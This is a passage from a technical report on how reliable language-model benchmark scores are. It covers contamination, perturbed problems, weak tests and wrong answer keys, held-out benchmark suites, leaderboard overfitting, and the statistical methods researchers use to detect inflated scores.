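| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

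Most models scored lower on the altered problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues mentioned contamination as a possible cause, but they also hypothesised more broadly that the language models of the time could not reason logically and instead imitated steps from their training data. Changing names and numbers barely affected GPT-4o's scores, however, so the broader claim depends mainly on the results for problems with added irrelevant clauses.

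### How much of the drop is chance?

Mirzadeh and colleagues reported that the drops in score on altered questions were statistically significant for most models. Their test compared each model's 50 scores on altered sets with its score on the original questions, and treated the original score as exact. But that score comes from only 100 questions, so at 80% it has a standard error of 4 points. A model could appear to drop by 5 points because chance had raised its original score.

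In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov reanalysed Mirzadeh and colleagues' results. After allowing for chance in the scores on both the original and altered problems, they found no significant difference for 21 of the 25 models. Three did significantly worse on the altered problems and one did significantly better. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues agreed that the drops would not be significant under these assumptions, but said that extensive statistical testing would add little to their main point.

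Two of the four significant results are doubtful. In the published table, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 7B have the same score (25.6%) and standard deviation on the altered problems, although they scored 50% and 33% on the originals. The two versions of Llama 3 8B also share a score of 74.6%. These look like copying errors, which would explain why the base version of Gemma 7B seems to lose 24 points and the base version of Llama 3 8B seems to gain 14.

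The reanalysis also argued that chance could explain the variation between sets. Phi-3.5 Mini's best and worst scores on the 50 altered sets were about 15 points apart, which Mirzadeh and colleagues took as a sign of fragile reasoning. But if a model has an 82% chance of solving each of 100 unrelated problems, its scores will have a standard deviation of 3.8 points, and Phi-3.5 Mini's scores on the 50 sets had a standard deviation of 3.4.

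On the other hand, the reanalysis was probably too cautious about the drops, because it treated the original and altered problems as unrelated. A difficult template is difficult in every version, and a comparison can take this into account. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, tested 20 of the open models again and fitted this formula to each one's answers:

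log( p / (1 − p) ) = a + b·v + u

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, v is 0 for an original problem and 1 for an altered one, u adjusts for each template's difficulty, and b measures the effect of the alteration. They estimated the uncertainty in b by recalculating it on 2,000 random selections of the templates. The effect was significant for 8 of the 20 models. They did not correct for testing 20 models, but chance alone would produce only about one significant result.

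The other 12 models may still have scored slightly lower on the altered problems, since 100 original problems are too few to detect a small drop. The ICLR Blogposts analysis ran a more sensitive test by combining seven models chosen to be reasonably independent of one another, and found some evidence of a general drop (p = 0.047). It therefore seems likely that altering the problems lowered scores, though by too little to establish for most individual models.

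### Are the altered problems harder?

The template for the toy problem requires a total between 100 and 500, up from 62 in the original, and an answer between 85 and 200, up from 14. Some models make more mistakes with longer numbers, so they could score lower even if they set up every problem correctly.

Ivanova and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by giving two models thousands of plain addition problems. From the results, they predicted that Phi-3.5 Mini would get all three sums in the toy problem right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges, and 86.6% with ranges close to the original numbers. This 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost on the whole test. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the predicted difference was only 0.8 points. But this is one template out of 100, and the others may have better ranges.

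Długosz and colleagues checked the whole set. They confirmed that its numbers were larger overall, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had concluded from the lengths of the answers. To measure the effect on scores, they added up the base-10 logarithms of all the whole numbers in each problem:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

γ is 5.1 for the original toy problem and 6.4 for the version with 190 toys. Once the formula included γ, altering the problems no longer had a significant effect for four of the eight models.

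Arithmetic could therefore plausibly explain part of the drop in those four models, but this result does not prove that it explains the whole drop. The altered problems tend to have larger numbers, so it is hard for the formula to separate the effect of number size from the effect of altering the problem, and either can lose statistical significance when both are included. A better experiment would draw new numbers of the same size as the originals, so that number size could not explain any remaining drop.

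### The irrelevant clause

The largest drops in *GSM-Symbolic* came from adding irrelevant clauses to the problems, and they were statistically significant for every model. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

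This test measures something different from contamination. The models used a number they should have ignored, rather than repeating a memorised answer to the original problem. A model that had never seen GSM8K could make the same mistake, perhaps because nearly every number in a school problem is needed to solve it.

Some of the clauses may also have been ambiguous. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (March 2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, which was in the original study, and two newer models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Apple had not released the original clauses, so Opus wrote 945 new ones, and GPT-5.5 judged whether each was irrelevant. It rejected, for example, a remark that the same bags "used to contain 8 kgs each" last season. Scores fell about as much as in 2024 when all the clauses were used, but by 0 to 2 points with the 117 that GPT-5.5 accepted, and none of those smaller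 drops was significant.

The rerun is good evidence that ambiguity caused much of the drop on its own questions, but it doesn't establish what happened in 2024. The kiwi problem, for instance, is not very ambiguous. Using a model as the judge is also slightly circular, because the clauses it labels irrelevant are likely to be the ones that other models can ignore. A second judge, Opus, accepted 36% of the clauses, compared with 12% for the first judge, and the drops were still not significant.

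Recent evidence suggests that the strongest models also handle simple rewording best. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) reworded high-school problems without changing their content and tested 34 models. Smaller models' scores fell by 9% to 11%, while those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were comparatively stable. Reworded tests are therefore now most useful for checking small models.

### Edits that break the solution method

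Changing the numbers in a problem can expose a memorised answer, but a model may also have memorised a method and apply it where it no longer works. To test for both, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, had 12 doctoral students edit 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, each in two ways. Both edits changed equally few words, but one changed the answer and kept the method valid, while the other made the original method fail.

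In an example of the second kind, three of ten people at a round table are chosen at random to give a presentation. The original problem is to find the probability that the three are sitting in consecutive seats. There are 120 groups of three and 10 of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. In the edited problem, the three present in a specific order, and the second presenter must have been sitting next to both the first and the third. There are 720 ordered choices. The second presenter can be anyone, and the two neighbours can go in either order, so 20 choices succeed and the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced this to the original problem and answered 1/12.

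The first kind of edit is better for detecting memorised problems, because it should leave the difficulty about the same. Huang and colleagues also took 164 problems from MATH's training set, which developers may legitimately use, and 115 from its test set. This gives a useful comparison, because training-set problems are more likely to have been in a model's training data:

| Model | Training set: original | Training set: same method | Test set: original | Test set: same method |
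|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath 13B | 32.3% | 7.3% | 5.2% | 7.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 45.1% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 26.1% |
| NuminaMath 7B | 51.2% | 44.5% | 33.0% | 33.9% |
| GPT-4o | 68.9% | 61.0% | 64.4% | 63.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.8% | 57.3% | 67.0% | 60.0% |
| o1-mini | 93.9% | 93.3% | 94.8% | 97.4% |

MetaMath solved 53 of the 164 training-set problems but only 12 after the edits. On the test-set problems, the number it solved rose from 6 to 9. If the edits had made problems harder in general, the test-set scores should have fallen too, so MetaMath had almost certainly memorised many training-set solutions. The smaller drops for Llama and NuminaMath follow the same pattern. These drops show that the method can detect memorisation. They are not evidence of cheating, because they occurred on problems the models were allowed to learn from.

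Claude 3.5 Sonnet also lost seven percentage points on the test-set problems. The drop is consistent with a leak of the test, but it amounts to eight of 115 answers, and the edits may have made a few problems harder.

Every model did much worse on the problems changed so that the original method no longer worked. GPT-4o's overall score fell from 67.0% on the original problems to 39.4%, and o1-mini's fell from 94.3% to 78.5%. The changed problems are harder by design, so memorization cannot explain the whole drop. o1-mini's score fell about as much on problems from the test set (17 points) as on those from the training set (15 points), so there is no sign that its drop depended on having seen particular problems.

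The wrong answers are more informative. Huang and colleagues read 20 from o1-mini and 20 from Claude, and attributed 40% and 25% respectively to methods or assumptions carried over from the original problem. The samples are small, and it takes judgement to tell a carried-over assumption from an ordinary misreading. Another experiment supports their interpretation, since it showed that seeing a similar problem can mislead a model as well as help it. When they put the original problem and its solution in the prompt, models solved some edited problems they had previously failed, but failed others they had previously solved. For most models the net gain was under five points.

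### Changed coding tasks

DeepSWE is a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks for coding agents. According to Epoch AI, the tasks were written from scratch and never added to the public software they concern. In October 2026, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 of these tasks and updates the official solutions and hidden tests to match. One change requires lowercase filenames. Many agents scored much lower on the changed tasks.

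Qin and colleagues repeated the comparison for two models in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*:

| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi-K3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 89 original tasks | 75.8% | 83.8% |
| 89 changed tasks | 62.5% | 68.0% |
| Drop in points | 13.3 | 15.8 |

Each score is a pass@1, averaged over four attempts per original task and two per changed task. Having fewer attempts makes the changed-task scores noisier but should not lower them. Chance is unlikely to explain two drops this large. But the 2.5-point difference between the drops is far too small to show that Kimi depends more on familiar tasks than DeepSeek does.

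Qin and colleagues suggest that the models may have overfitted to the original benchmark, but the changed tasks could also be harder. If each change added one requirement, and agents overlooked it in 18% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, DeepSeek's score would fall from 75.8% to 62.2% and Kimi's from 83.8% to 68.7%. Those scores are very close to the actual results, and they would occur even if neither model had seen the original tasks. The models also rank in the same order on both versions, as the ImageNet programs did on slightly harder photographs.

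Several experiments could separate the two explanations:

- Test a capable model whose training ended before DeepSWE came out. If its score does not fall, the changes probably did not make the tasks harder.
- Give programmers who know neither version one of the two at random, and compare their success rates and times.
- Run the old hidden tests on the agents' failed attempts. An attempt that passes the old tests but fails the new ones solved the original task instead of the changed one. This would show how the agents fail, though carelessness could produce the same pattern as memory.
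- For a future benchmark, write two versions of every task before release and publish one of each pair at random. Any difference in difficulty should then average out.

The last design is the most convincing because it does not require anyone to judge which version is harder, but it works only if the unpublished versions stay secret.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

A score can also be wrong because the grading misses errors. HumanEval has fewer than eight hidden tests per task, and a faulty program can pass them all. For example, if a task asks for the largest number in a list, a program that starts with 0 and replaces it with any larger number it finds will work on every list of positive numbers, but it will return 0 instead of −2 for [−5, −2]. HumanEval+ has about 80 times as many tests, to catch such errors.

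*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) looked for weak tests in two parts of SWE-bench, Lite and Verified. GPT-4o wrote additional tests for each task, and the researchers ran them on the official repair and the agents' submitted repairs. When an agent's repair behaved differently from the official one, two people with software testing experience decided whether the original tests had been inadequate.

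One task involved a function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values, even when some are missing. The original test removed x and y from the same rows. An agent's repair deleted missing values from the x and y lists separately, which passed that test because both lists stayed the same length. When only an x value was missing, the lists had different lengths and the program stopped with an error.

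The search found inadequate tests in 26 of Verified's 500 tasks and 23 of Lite's 300. The researchers also corrected faults in the program that reads the test results. In total, 345 repairs that had counted as successes turned out to be wrong. That averages only about four repairs per entry across the two leaderboards, or roughly one percentage point, but it changed 11 positions on the Verified leaderboard and 18 on the Lite one. Amazon's agent, previously alone in first place on Verified, ended up tied with the former runner-up, devlo.

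These counts are probably too low, because the method can find a weakness only if GPT-4o writes a test that exposes it. SWE-bench Verified also had the opposite problem. OpenAI found that some of its tests rejected correct solutions. For a newer benchmark, *SWE-Bench ProMax*, people reviewed the tests for both problems.

### Wrong answer keys

In mathematics and multiple-choice tests, the equivalent fault is a wrong official answer. For MMLU-Redux, reviewers re-examined thousands of MMLU questions and estimated that about 6.5% contained an error, such as a wrong official answer, unclear wording or more than one correct option. GSM8K-Platinum is a corrected version of the GSM8K test, for which reviewers checked the problems that leading models had got wrong.

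A few errors hardly matter when models score 50%, but they matter a great deal near the top. Suppose a share e of the keys is wrong. If a model answers a share a of the other questions correctly, and gives the official wrong answer to a share m of the questions with bad keys, its score is

score = (1 − e)·a + e·m

Suppose 3% of a test's answer keys are wrong and neither of two models ever gives those wrong answers. Model A answers 99% of the other questions correctly and model B answers 96%, so they score 96.0% and 93.1%. Model B makes four times as many mistakes as model A on the correctly keyed questions, but it has fewer than twice as many answers marked wrong.

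If model B had memorised the wrong keys from a leaked copy of the test, it would gain the full 3 points for them and score 96.1%, slightly ahead of the better model. Correcting the keys would restore the right order. Matching wrong keys unusually often is also a sign of contamination, unless the official answer is a mistake that people or models commonly make.

Differences at the top of older leaderboards are often smaller than this. On Vals AI's *MATH 500*, which the company has since retired because of saturation, the top three models in January 2026 scored 96.4%, 96.2% and 96.0%, with one question separating each from the next. Correcting the answer keys to two questions could have swapped first and third place. Artificial Analysis gives the third-place model, GPT-5, 99.4% on a test of the same name and size. That 17-question difference, which may come from the marking, the prompt or the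 time allowed for reasoning, is more than eight times the gap between first and third place.

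## Does a gain carry over to other benchmarks?

A different benchmark of the same skill can often reveal that a model has practiced a particular style of question, which newly written questions in the same style cannot. If a new training method makes a model better at arithmetic, the model should also improve on arithmetic questions that other people wrote in another format. The strength of this evidence depends on which benchmark the researchers chose and whether they chose it before they knew the result.

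### Development and unseen suites

Some developers build this check into their work by using two groups of benchmarks. They use the development suite to choose between datasets or settings, and run the unseen suite only once those choices are final.

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *Tülu 3*, a post-training recipe for Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. Their development suite included MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval, BigBench-Hard (a set of difficult reasoning tasks) and IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The unseen suite covered the same skills with MMLU-Pro, GPQA, AGIEval, DeepMind Mathematics, BigCodeBench and two new tests of instruction following. One of these, IFEval-OOD, has 52 kinds of instruction that IFEval lacks, such as requiring each word of a reply to start with the next letter of the alphabet.

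The recipe has three stages: fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The table shows how many points the last two stages added to the scores of models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

| Development → unseen benchmark | 8B: development | 8B: unseen | 70B: development | 70B: unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
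| MMLU → GPQA | +2.3 | +3.8 | +4.2 | +4.7 |
| BigBench-Hard → AGIEval | −1.9 | +3.1 | −0.7 | +1.8 |
| MATH → DeepMind Mathematics | +12.2 | +3.1 | +9.3 | +0.1 |
| HumanEval → BigCodeBench | −2.3 | −4.1 | −0.5 | +9.4 |
| IFEval → IFEval-OOD | +9.6 | +6.7 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Average | +3.9 | +2.5 | +2.6 | +3.4 |

The gains carried over on average, as Lambert and colleagues concluded, with a large exception in mathematics. The 70B model gained 9.3 points on MATH but almost nothing on DeepMind Mathematics. The researchers attribute this mainly to format. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and their models had learned to use it everywhere. DeepMind Mathematics does not require LaTeX, and using it there disrupted the models' reasoning and interfered with the automatic extraction of their answers.

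A second experiment is more revealing because it links gains to particular training data. The researchers repeated the first stage for the 8B model several times, leaving out a different part of the data each time. Without the mathematics data, the score fell by 8.0 points on MATH and 9.0 points on DeepMind Mathematics, so the gain from that data carried over in full. Without a collection of synthetic examples aimed at particular skills, the score fell by 19.2 points on IFEval but rose by 0.4 points on IFEval-OOD. Those examples had apparently taught the model to follow only IFEval's 25 kinds of instruction.

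Lambert and colleagues also argue that models in general overfit to IFEval, because all the models they tested scored far lower on IFEval-OOD. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, for example, scored 80.6% on IFEval and 26.1% on IFEval-OOD. This comparison is weaker evidence, since IFEval-OOD's instructions may be harder.

### How the Olmo models did

The Allen Institute for AI, which produced Tülu 3, also holds back benchmarks when it builds its Olmo base models. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) used MMLU and five other benchmarks to develop OLMo 2 and held out AGIEval, MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. The 7B model scored an average of 8.0 points higher than the previous version on the development benchmarks, 6.5 points higher on AGIEval, 8.9 on MMLU-Pro and 19.2 on TriviaQA. These gains are good signs of general improvement, though the new model was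 also trained with nearly twice as much computation.

The GSM8K score rose by 39.8 points, but GSM8K was a poor choice for an unseen benchmark. When the team noticed that its models were bad at mathematics, it used 200 of the 1,319 test problems to choose better training data and reported final scores on the other 1,119. The data it chose included GSM8K's own training problems and a large synthetic collection derived from TinyGSM, which imitates GSM8K. Those 1,119 problems were still unseen, but the model had been trained intensively on similar ones.

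Walsh and colleagues ask every developer to declare which benchmarks it monitored during development. Without this information, comparisons between models can be unfair, because a benchmark that was unseen for OLMo 2 may have guided the development of rival models.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a much larger development suite and four held-out benchmarks that the team did not run on the base models before release: MMLU-Pro, DeepMind Mathematics, BigBench-Hard and LBPP, a set of Python tasks. In math and coding, most of the 32B model's improvement over OLMo 2 carried over to the held-out benchmarks. It scored 12.8 points higher than OLMo 2 on MATH and 7.6 higher on DeepMind Mathematics. Its average on the development suite's coding benchmarks rose by 19.2 points, and its LBPP score rose by 13.6.

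Comparisons with other developers' models were less consistent. Olmo 3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B averaged 61.9% and 62.0% on the development suite's mathematics benchmarks, but Llama scored 40.3% on DeepMind Mathematics and Olmo 3 scored 29.6%. Olmo 3's developers may have tuned its training to the benchmarks they tracked. Llama's training data may also have included more questions like DeepMind's, which nobody outside Meta can check.

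Holding back a benchmark also becomes less effective over time. MMLU-Pro was in the unseen suites of Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, so the institute had already published results on it twice by the third project. Whether a benchmark counts as unseen depends on which decisions it was held back from. BigBench-Hard, for example, was unseen for the Olmo 3 base model but belonged to the suite that guided its post-training.

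### Choosing a second benchmark

A useful second benchmark tests the same skill with questions from a different source. HumanEval+ does not meet this standard for HumanEval because it uses the same tasks. MMLU-Pro extends MMLU, so it is not fully independent either.

Judging whether two benchmarks test the same skill takes evidence. The Olmo 3 team collected about 23,000 scores from 70 models and grouped benchmarks that ranked the models similarly. This is better than relying on names, but two benchmarks can also rank models similarly because they share a format. Conversely, two mathematics benchmarks can rank models differently. In the results that *Olmo 3* gives for smaller models, Gaperon 8B scores 8.2% on MATH and 34.1% on DeepMind Mathematics, while Olmo 3 7B scores 40.0% and 23.7%, so the two benchmarks clearly reward different preparation.

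The second benchmark should also differ in format and marking, so that a gain from practising one format does not appear on both. But a difference in format can hide a real gain. Lambert and colleagues tried two prompts for DeepMind Mathematics, and switching between them raised Qwen 2.5 7B's score from 21.2% to 54.7% but lowered an older Tülu model's from 21.7% to 13.6%. It is therefore safer to use two additional benchmarks, one in the original format and one in another. If a gain appears only on the additional benchmark in the original format, it probably comes from the format.

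The benchmark's score must also have room to move. In the Tülu 3 results, the 70B model already solved about 93% of HumanEval's tasks within ten attempts, so HumanEval could hardly register an improvement in coding. BigCodeBench did register one, with scores rising from 12.2% to 21.6%. Very hard benchmarks can also miss improvements because scores stay near the bottom of the scale, which is why TrueDetective gave little evidence of whether Olmo 3's gains on murder mysteries carried over.

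For small models, which score near chance on many benchmarks, the Olmo 3 team uses a more sensitive measure that does not require the model to get the answer right:

bits per byte = −log₂ p(official answer | question) / length of the answer in bytes

A model that raises the probability of a four-byte answer from 1/256 to 1/16 improves from 2 bits per byte to 1, even if its answer is still wrong. Bits per byte can therefore show progress long before accuracy does, but it does not protect against leaks, because memorising the answers also lowers it.

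Finally, the benchmark needs enough questions. The Tülu 3 suite's version of BigCodeBench has 148 tasks, so the 8B model's 4.1-point drop equals six tasks.

### Why a suite wears out

Developers who consult a development suite hundreds of times can fit their choices to its particular questions without training on any of them. An extreme case shows how. Suppose a contest has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a contestant who knows nothing submits random answers. Each submission gets a score near 50%, slightly above or below by luck. The contestant reverses every answer in the submissions that scored below 50%, then combines all the submissions by majority vote. After k submissions on n questions, the combined answers will score about

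Φ( √( 2k / (πn) ) )

where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 submissions the score is about 60%, and with 500 it is about 71%. On new questions it would still be 50%. The contestant has learned about the answers only through the scores.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a defence in *The reusable holdout* (2015). Their method compares a result on the training data with the result on the held-out data. If the two are close, the analyst sees only the training result. If they differ by more than a set threshold, the analyst sees the held-out result with a little random noise added. Each answer reveals very little about the held-out data, so analysts can ask many more questions before it stops being a reliable test.

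Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler rule for public contests. The leaderboard shows a new score only when a submission beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. The contestant with random answers would learn almost nothing, because few random submissions beat the best so far by enough. The protection weakens if people open several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that, apart from slowly growing factors, the number of test questions needed is proportional to

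M / ε³

where M is the number of accounts and ε is the largest error the organiser will accept. Doubling the number of accounts doubles the questions required, and halving the error takes eight times as many.

In practice, ordinary contestants seem to inflate scores much less than this theory allows. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, divides its test data into a public part, which determines the scores people see during a contest, and a private part, which determines the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), by Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues, compared scores on the two parts in more than a hundred contests and found little sign that repeated submissions had inflated the public scores. The ImageNet retest supports this, since the programs kept their order on new photographs after years of competition on the old ones.

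These results are reassuring about choosing between models by their scores, but language-model developers can also tailor training data to a benchmark. They can read the questions a model got wrong and write data to fix those mistakes, or collect text that resembles the benchmark. Kaggle contestants can do neither because they see only a score for the hidden test. The choice of data for OLMo 2 after its poor results on 200 GSM8K problems shows how strong the effect of tailoring data can be.

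### ConStat: predicting one score from another

Two benchmarks are rarely equally difficult, so a model's scores on them will differ even if neither score is inflated. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, use other models to estimate how large the difference should be. They define contamination as a score that is too high relative to the score on a similar benchmark, whatever the cause, so their method estimates what this report calls inflation.

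The method begins with a group of reference models that have taken both benchmarks. Suppose there are five of them. Their scores on each benchmark, sorted from best to worst, are:

| Position | Second benchmark | Original benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 85% |
| 2 | 60% | 65% |
| 3 | 50% | 55% |
| 4 | 30% | 40% |
| 5 | 20% | 30% |

The two scores in a row may belong to different models, because the method matches scores by rank. The third-highest score is 50% on the second benchmark and 55% on the original, so the method treats these scores as equivalent. It then fits a smooth curve through the five points.

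Now suppose a new model scores 56% on the second benchmark and 73% on the original. On a straight line between the second and third rows, 56% corresponds to 61%. The estimated inflation is therefore

δ = actual score − expected score = 73 − 61 = 12 points

Simply subtracting the new model's two scores would have given 17 points, of which 5 come from the difference in difficulty.

To test whether chance could explain the 12 points, the method resamples the questions and the reference models, allowing repeats, and recalculates δ each time. Suppose the results average 12 with a standard deviation of 4. They vary around 12 roughly as the estimate would vary around the true value. If the true value were zero, the estimate would be 12 points too high, so the p-value is the share of results at least 12 points above their average, meaning 24 or more. Since 24 is three standard deviations above the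 average, the p-value is about 0.1%.

Dekoninck and colleagues tested the method on 61 models that they had deliberately trained on benchmark questions or paraphrases of them. It detected contamination in 98% of these models when the second benchmark consisted of newly generated questions, and its estimates closely matched the true inflation in scores (r² = 0.94). Because all 61 models were contaminated, this test could not measure the method's false positive rate.

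They then examined published models, using 20 well-known models as references. Mistral 7B scored 39.0% on GSM8K, about 8 points more than its results on synthetic problems predicted. The three highest-ranked 7B models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, had GSM8K scores about 7 points too high. When the researchers used entirely different benchmarks for comparison, the excess was over 10 points. They suspect selection, since the leaderboard had thousands of models and many people chose their settings by benchmark score. This looks like the overfitting from repeated test-set use that Roelofs and colleagues did not find on Kaggle, although training on similar data could also explain it.

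The result depends heavily on the choice of second benchmark. Microsoft's Phi-2 scored 39 points higher on GSM8K than expected from its score on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test. Yet it scored only 3 to 6 points lower on GSM1k, a newly written copy of GSM8K, so memorised problems cannot explain most of the 39-point gap. Dekoninck and colleagues offer a better explanation: Phi-2 was trained to reason in steps, and GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while their version of MathQA required it to choose a letter immediately.

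Contaminated reference models would raise the expected score and hide some inflation. Dekoninck and colleagues reply that people mainly use benchmarks to choose between models, and that relative scores are enough for this purpose. Relative scores are enough if the inflation is about equal across the models.

### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) studied unequal practice in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about an evaluation during training, and do not consider it cheating. The term covers benchmark-targeted training, practice with question formats, and choosing data by its effect on benchmark scores. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a particularly direct version, in which a program scores web documents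 by their similarity to benchmark questions and keeps the top 10% of the text.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023, when developers began to report such practices. Larger models with more training data do better, so they separated this effect from that of age with the formula

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θ · N + r

Here C is the computation used in training, c is the point below which models only guess, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal computation. This advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

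They then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice material, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, which cut the newer models' advantage to a statistically insignificant half a point on each benchmark.

Several further experiments suggest that practice caused the original difference:

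- Fine-tuning only the older models on the practice material gave them an advantage of 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K over their original versions, similar to the advantage of the newer models.
- On ARC-Challenge, newer models had no advantage when the test ranked the full text of each answer. When the researchers listed the options and asked for a letter, the newer models were 12 points ahead.
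- On MMLU, the reverse change cut the newer models' advantage from 7 points to less than 1.

The results of the format experiments are hard to explain if leaked questions were the main cause, because a model that had memorised the answers should score higher in both formats. Newer models seem to have been better at answering questions with lettered options, with little increase in knowledge.

The GSM8K result may also reflect a difference in skill, since practice with 600,000 mathematics problems presumably makes a model better at mathematics. The older models caught up because they could acquire the skill with little training, but before that the newer models really could solve more problems. That difference matters to someone who wants to use a model as it comes. A researcher who wants to know whether a new architecture or a better selection of web text caused it should compare the models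 after equal practice.

Equal practice also changed comparisons between model families. Before it, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 looked clearly better than Llama 2, and the Pythia models, whose training data probably contained little task material, scored no better than chance. Afterwards, all three families followed nearly the same trend relating scores to training computation. A paper on a new training method can easily compare models that have had unequal practice, because a new dataset may contain more exercises than the old one. Partly for this reason, the Olmo 3 team keeps question-and-answer data out of the first stage of training. Its large effect on scores could obscure differences between other sources of text.

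The adjustment needs suitable training data and access to the model. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) removes the need for separate training data by using reinforcement learning. Before the adjustment, GSM8K and MathQA ranked the same models quite differently, and afterwards the two rankings were much more alike. Some apparent differences in skill between two benchmarks may therefore be differences in familiarity. Neither method helps with a commercial model that outsiders cannot train.

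### Are rankings more reliable than scores?

Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote *The Ladder* and the study of equal practice, has argued that benchmarks can rank models correctly even when the scores are wrong. In Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". The argument rests on cases such as ImageNet, where the program with the highest score would have been a good choice even though its score was far too high.

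The reasoning is simple if each score is the sum of a model's ability and an advantage from being prepared for the test:

score of A − score of B = (ability of A − ability of B) + (advantage of A − advantage of B)

If both models have the same advantage, it cancels out, however large it is. The ImageNet programs were all trained on the same images, so their advantages were probably similar.

The strongest objection, from Hardt's own work with Dominguez-Olmedo and Dorner, is that language models learn from different data. Qwen 1.5 had more practice on the test task than Pythia, and this alone seems to have put it ahead. Leaked test data can have the same effect, and probably did for Baidu's ERNIE. Hardt's answer is to train every model on the task before the comparison, to equalise the advantage. The paper likens this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude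 were better prepared. Other athletes took up altitude training, which the organisers did not ban.

Giving models equal practice makes their ranking fairer, but the ranking then reflects what the models could become. Companies sell models as they are, and a user may prefer one that has already had the practice. A ranking also leaves out the size of the differences. A hospital needs a trustworthy score to judge whether the best available model makes few enough mistakes to be useful, and a researcher needs one to judge whether a new method is worth twice the computation.

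Researchers comparing training methods, though, can apply Hardt's argument by training the same base model on the same data with both the old and new methods. Any leak in that data then affects both results. The comparison can be sound even if both scores are inflated, unless one method causes more memorisation than the other.

### When should a gain carry over?

A method that improves one skill need not raise every score. Better arithmetic, for example, should not make a model know more history. For Olmo 3.1, the developers continued Olmo 3 Think 32B's reinforcement learning after its release, from 750 steps to 2,300. The score on IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, rose from 47.6% to 68.1%, and the 2025 AIME score rose from 72.5% to 78.1%. Two coding scores barely changed, and the score on AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges general chat replies,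 fell from 74.2% to 69.1%.

The flat coding scores are no reason to doubt the gains in instruction following. The fall on AlpacaEval is probably more than noise, since scores on that test typically varied by about 1.2 points between runs. That fall would be evidence against a claim that the longer training improved the model in general, but not against the narrower claim that it improved the model's mathematics and its ability to follow precise instructions.

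*GDPevo* (2026), which tests whether AI agents learn from experience with business tasks, treats this as a problem of test design. Each group has five training tasks and five test tasks in the same simulated business. The training tasks teach separate rules, and the test tasks combine them in new ways. If the test tasks repeated a procedure from training, an agent could succeed by copying it. If they had nothing in common with the training tasks, a lack of improvement would show only that the training contained nothing useful for the test. *GDPevo* therefore specifies in advance which parts of the test depend on which training tasks.

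Researchers can test their explanation for a gain by stating in advance which benchmark scores should rise if it is right and which should stay the same. A method meant to improve arithmetic, for example, should raise scores on several arithmetic tests but not on a history test. If the history score rises just as much, the model may only have become better at handling the answer format.

When a gain does not carry over to a second benchmark, it helps to know whether that benchmark could have detected it. In the Tülu 3 experiments, the mathematics data raised the 8B model's score on DeepMind Mathematics by 9.0 points, so that benchmark can detect improvement in a model of this size. Its difficulty therefore probably does not explain why the later stages added only 3.1 points there, compared with 12.2 on MATH. The model's habit of writing answers in LaTeX is a more likely explanation. The researchers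 could test this by marking the same answers again with a program that accepts LaTeX, and by training a version of the model to use plain notation. If the missing points came back, the model had learned mathematics that its original score did not reflect. If they did not, much of the gain on MATH was probably specific to that benchmark.

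## How much does a score change between runs of the same model or training recipe?

A gain on two benchmarks can still come from a single lucky training run, because both scores come from the same model. Researchers guard against this by repeating the work with different seeds, but "varying the seed" can refer to two different experiments.

In repeated sampling, researchers have one finished model answer the test again. In repeated training, they train a new model from the same recipe, with different starting parameters, a different order of data, or both.

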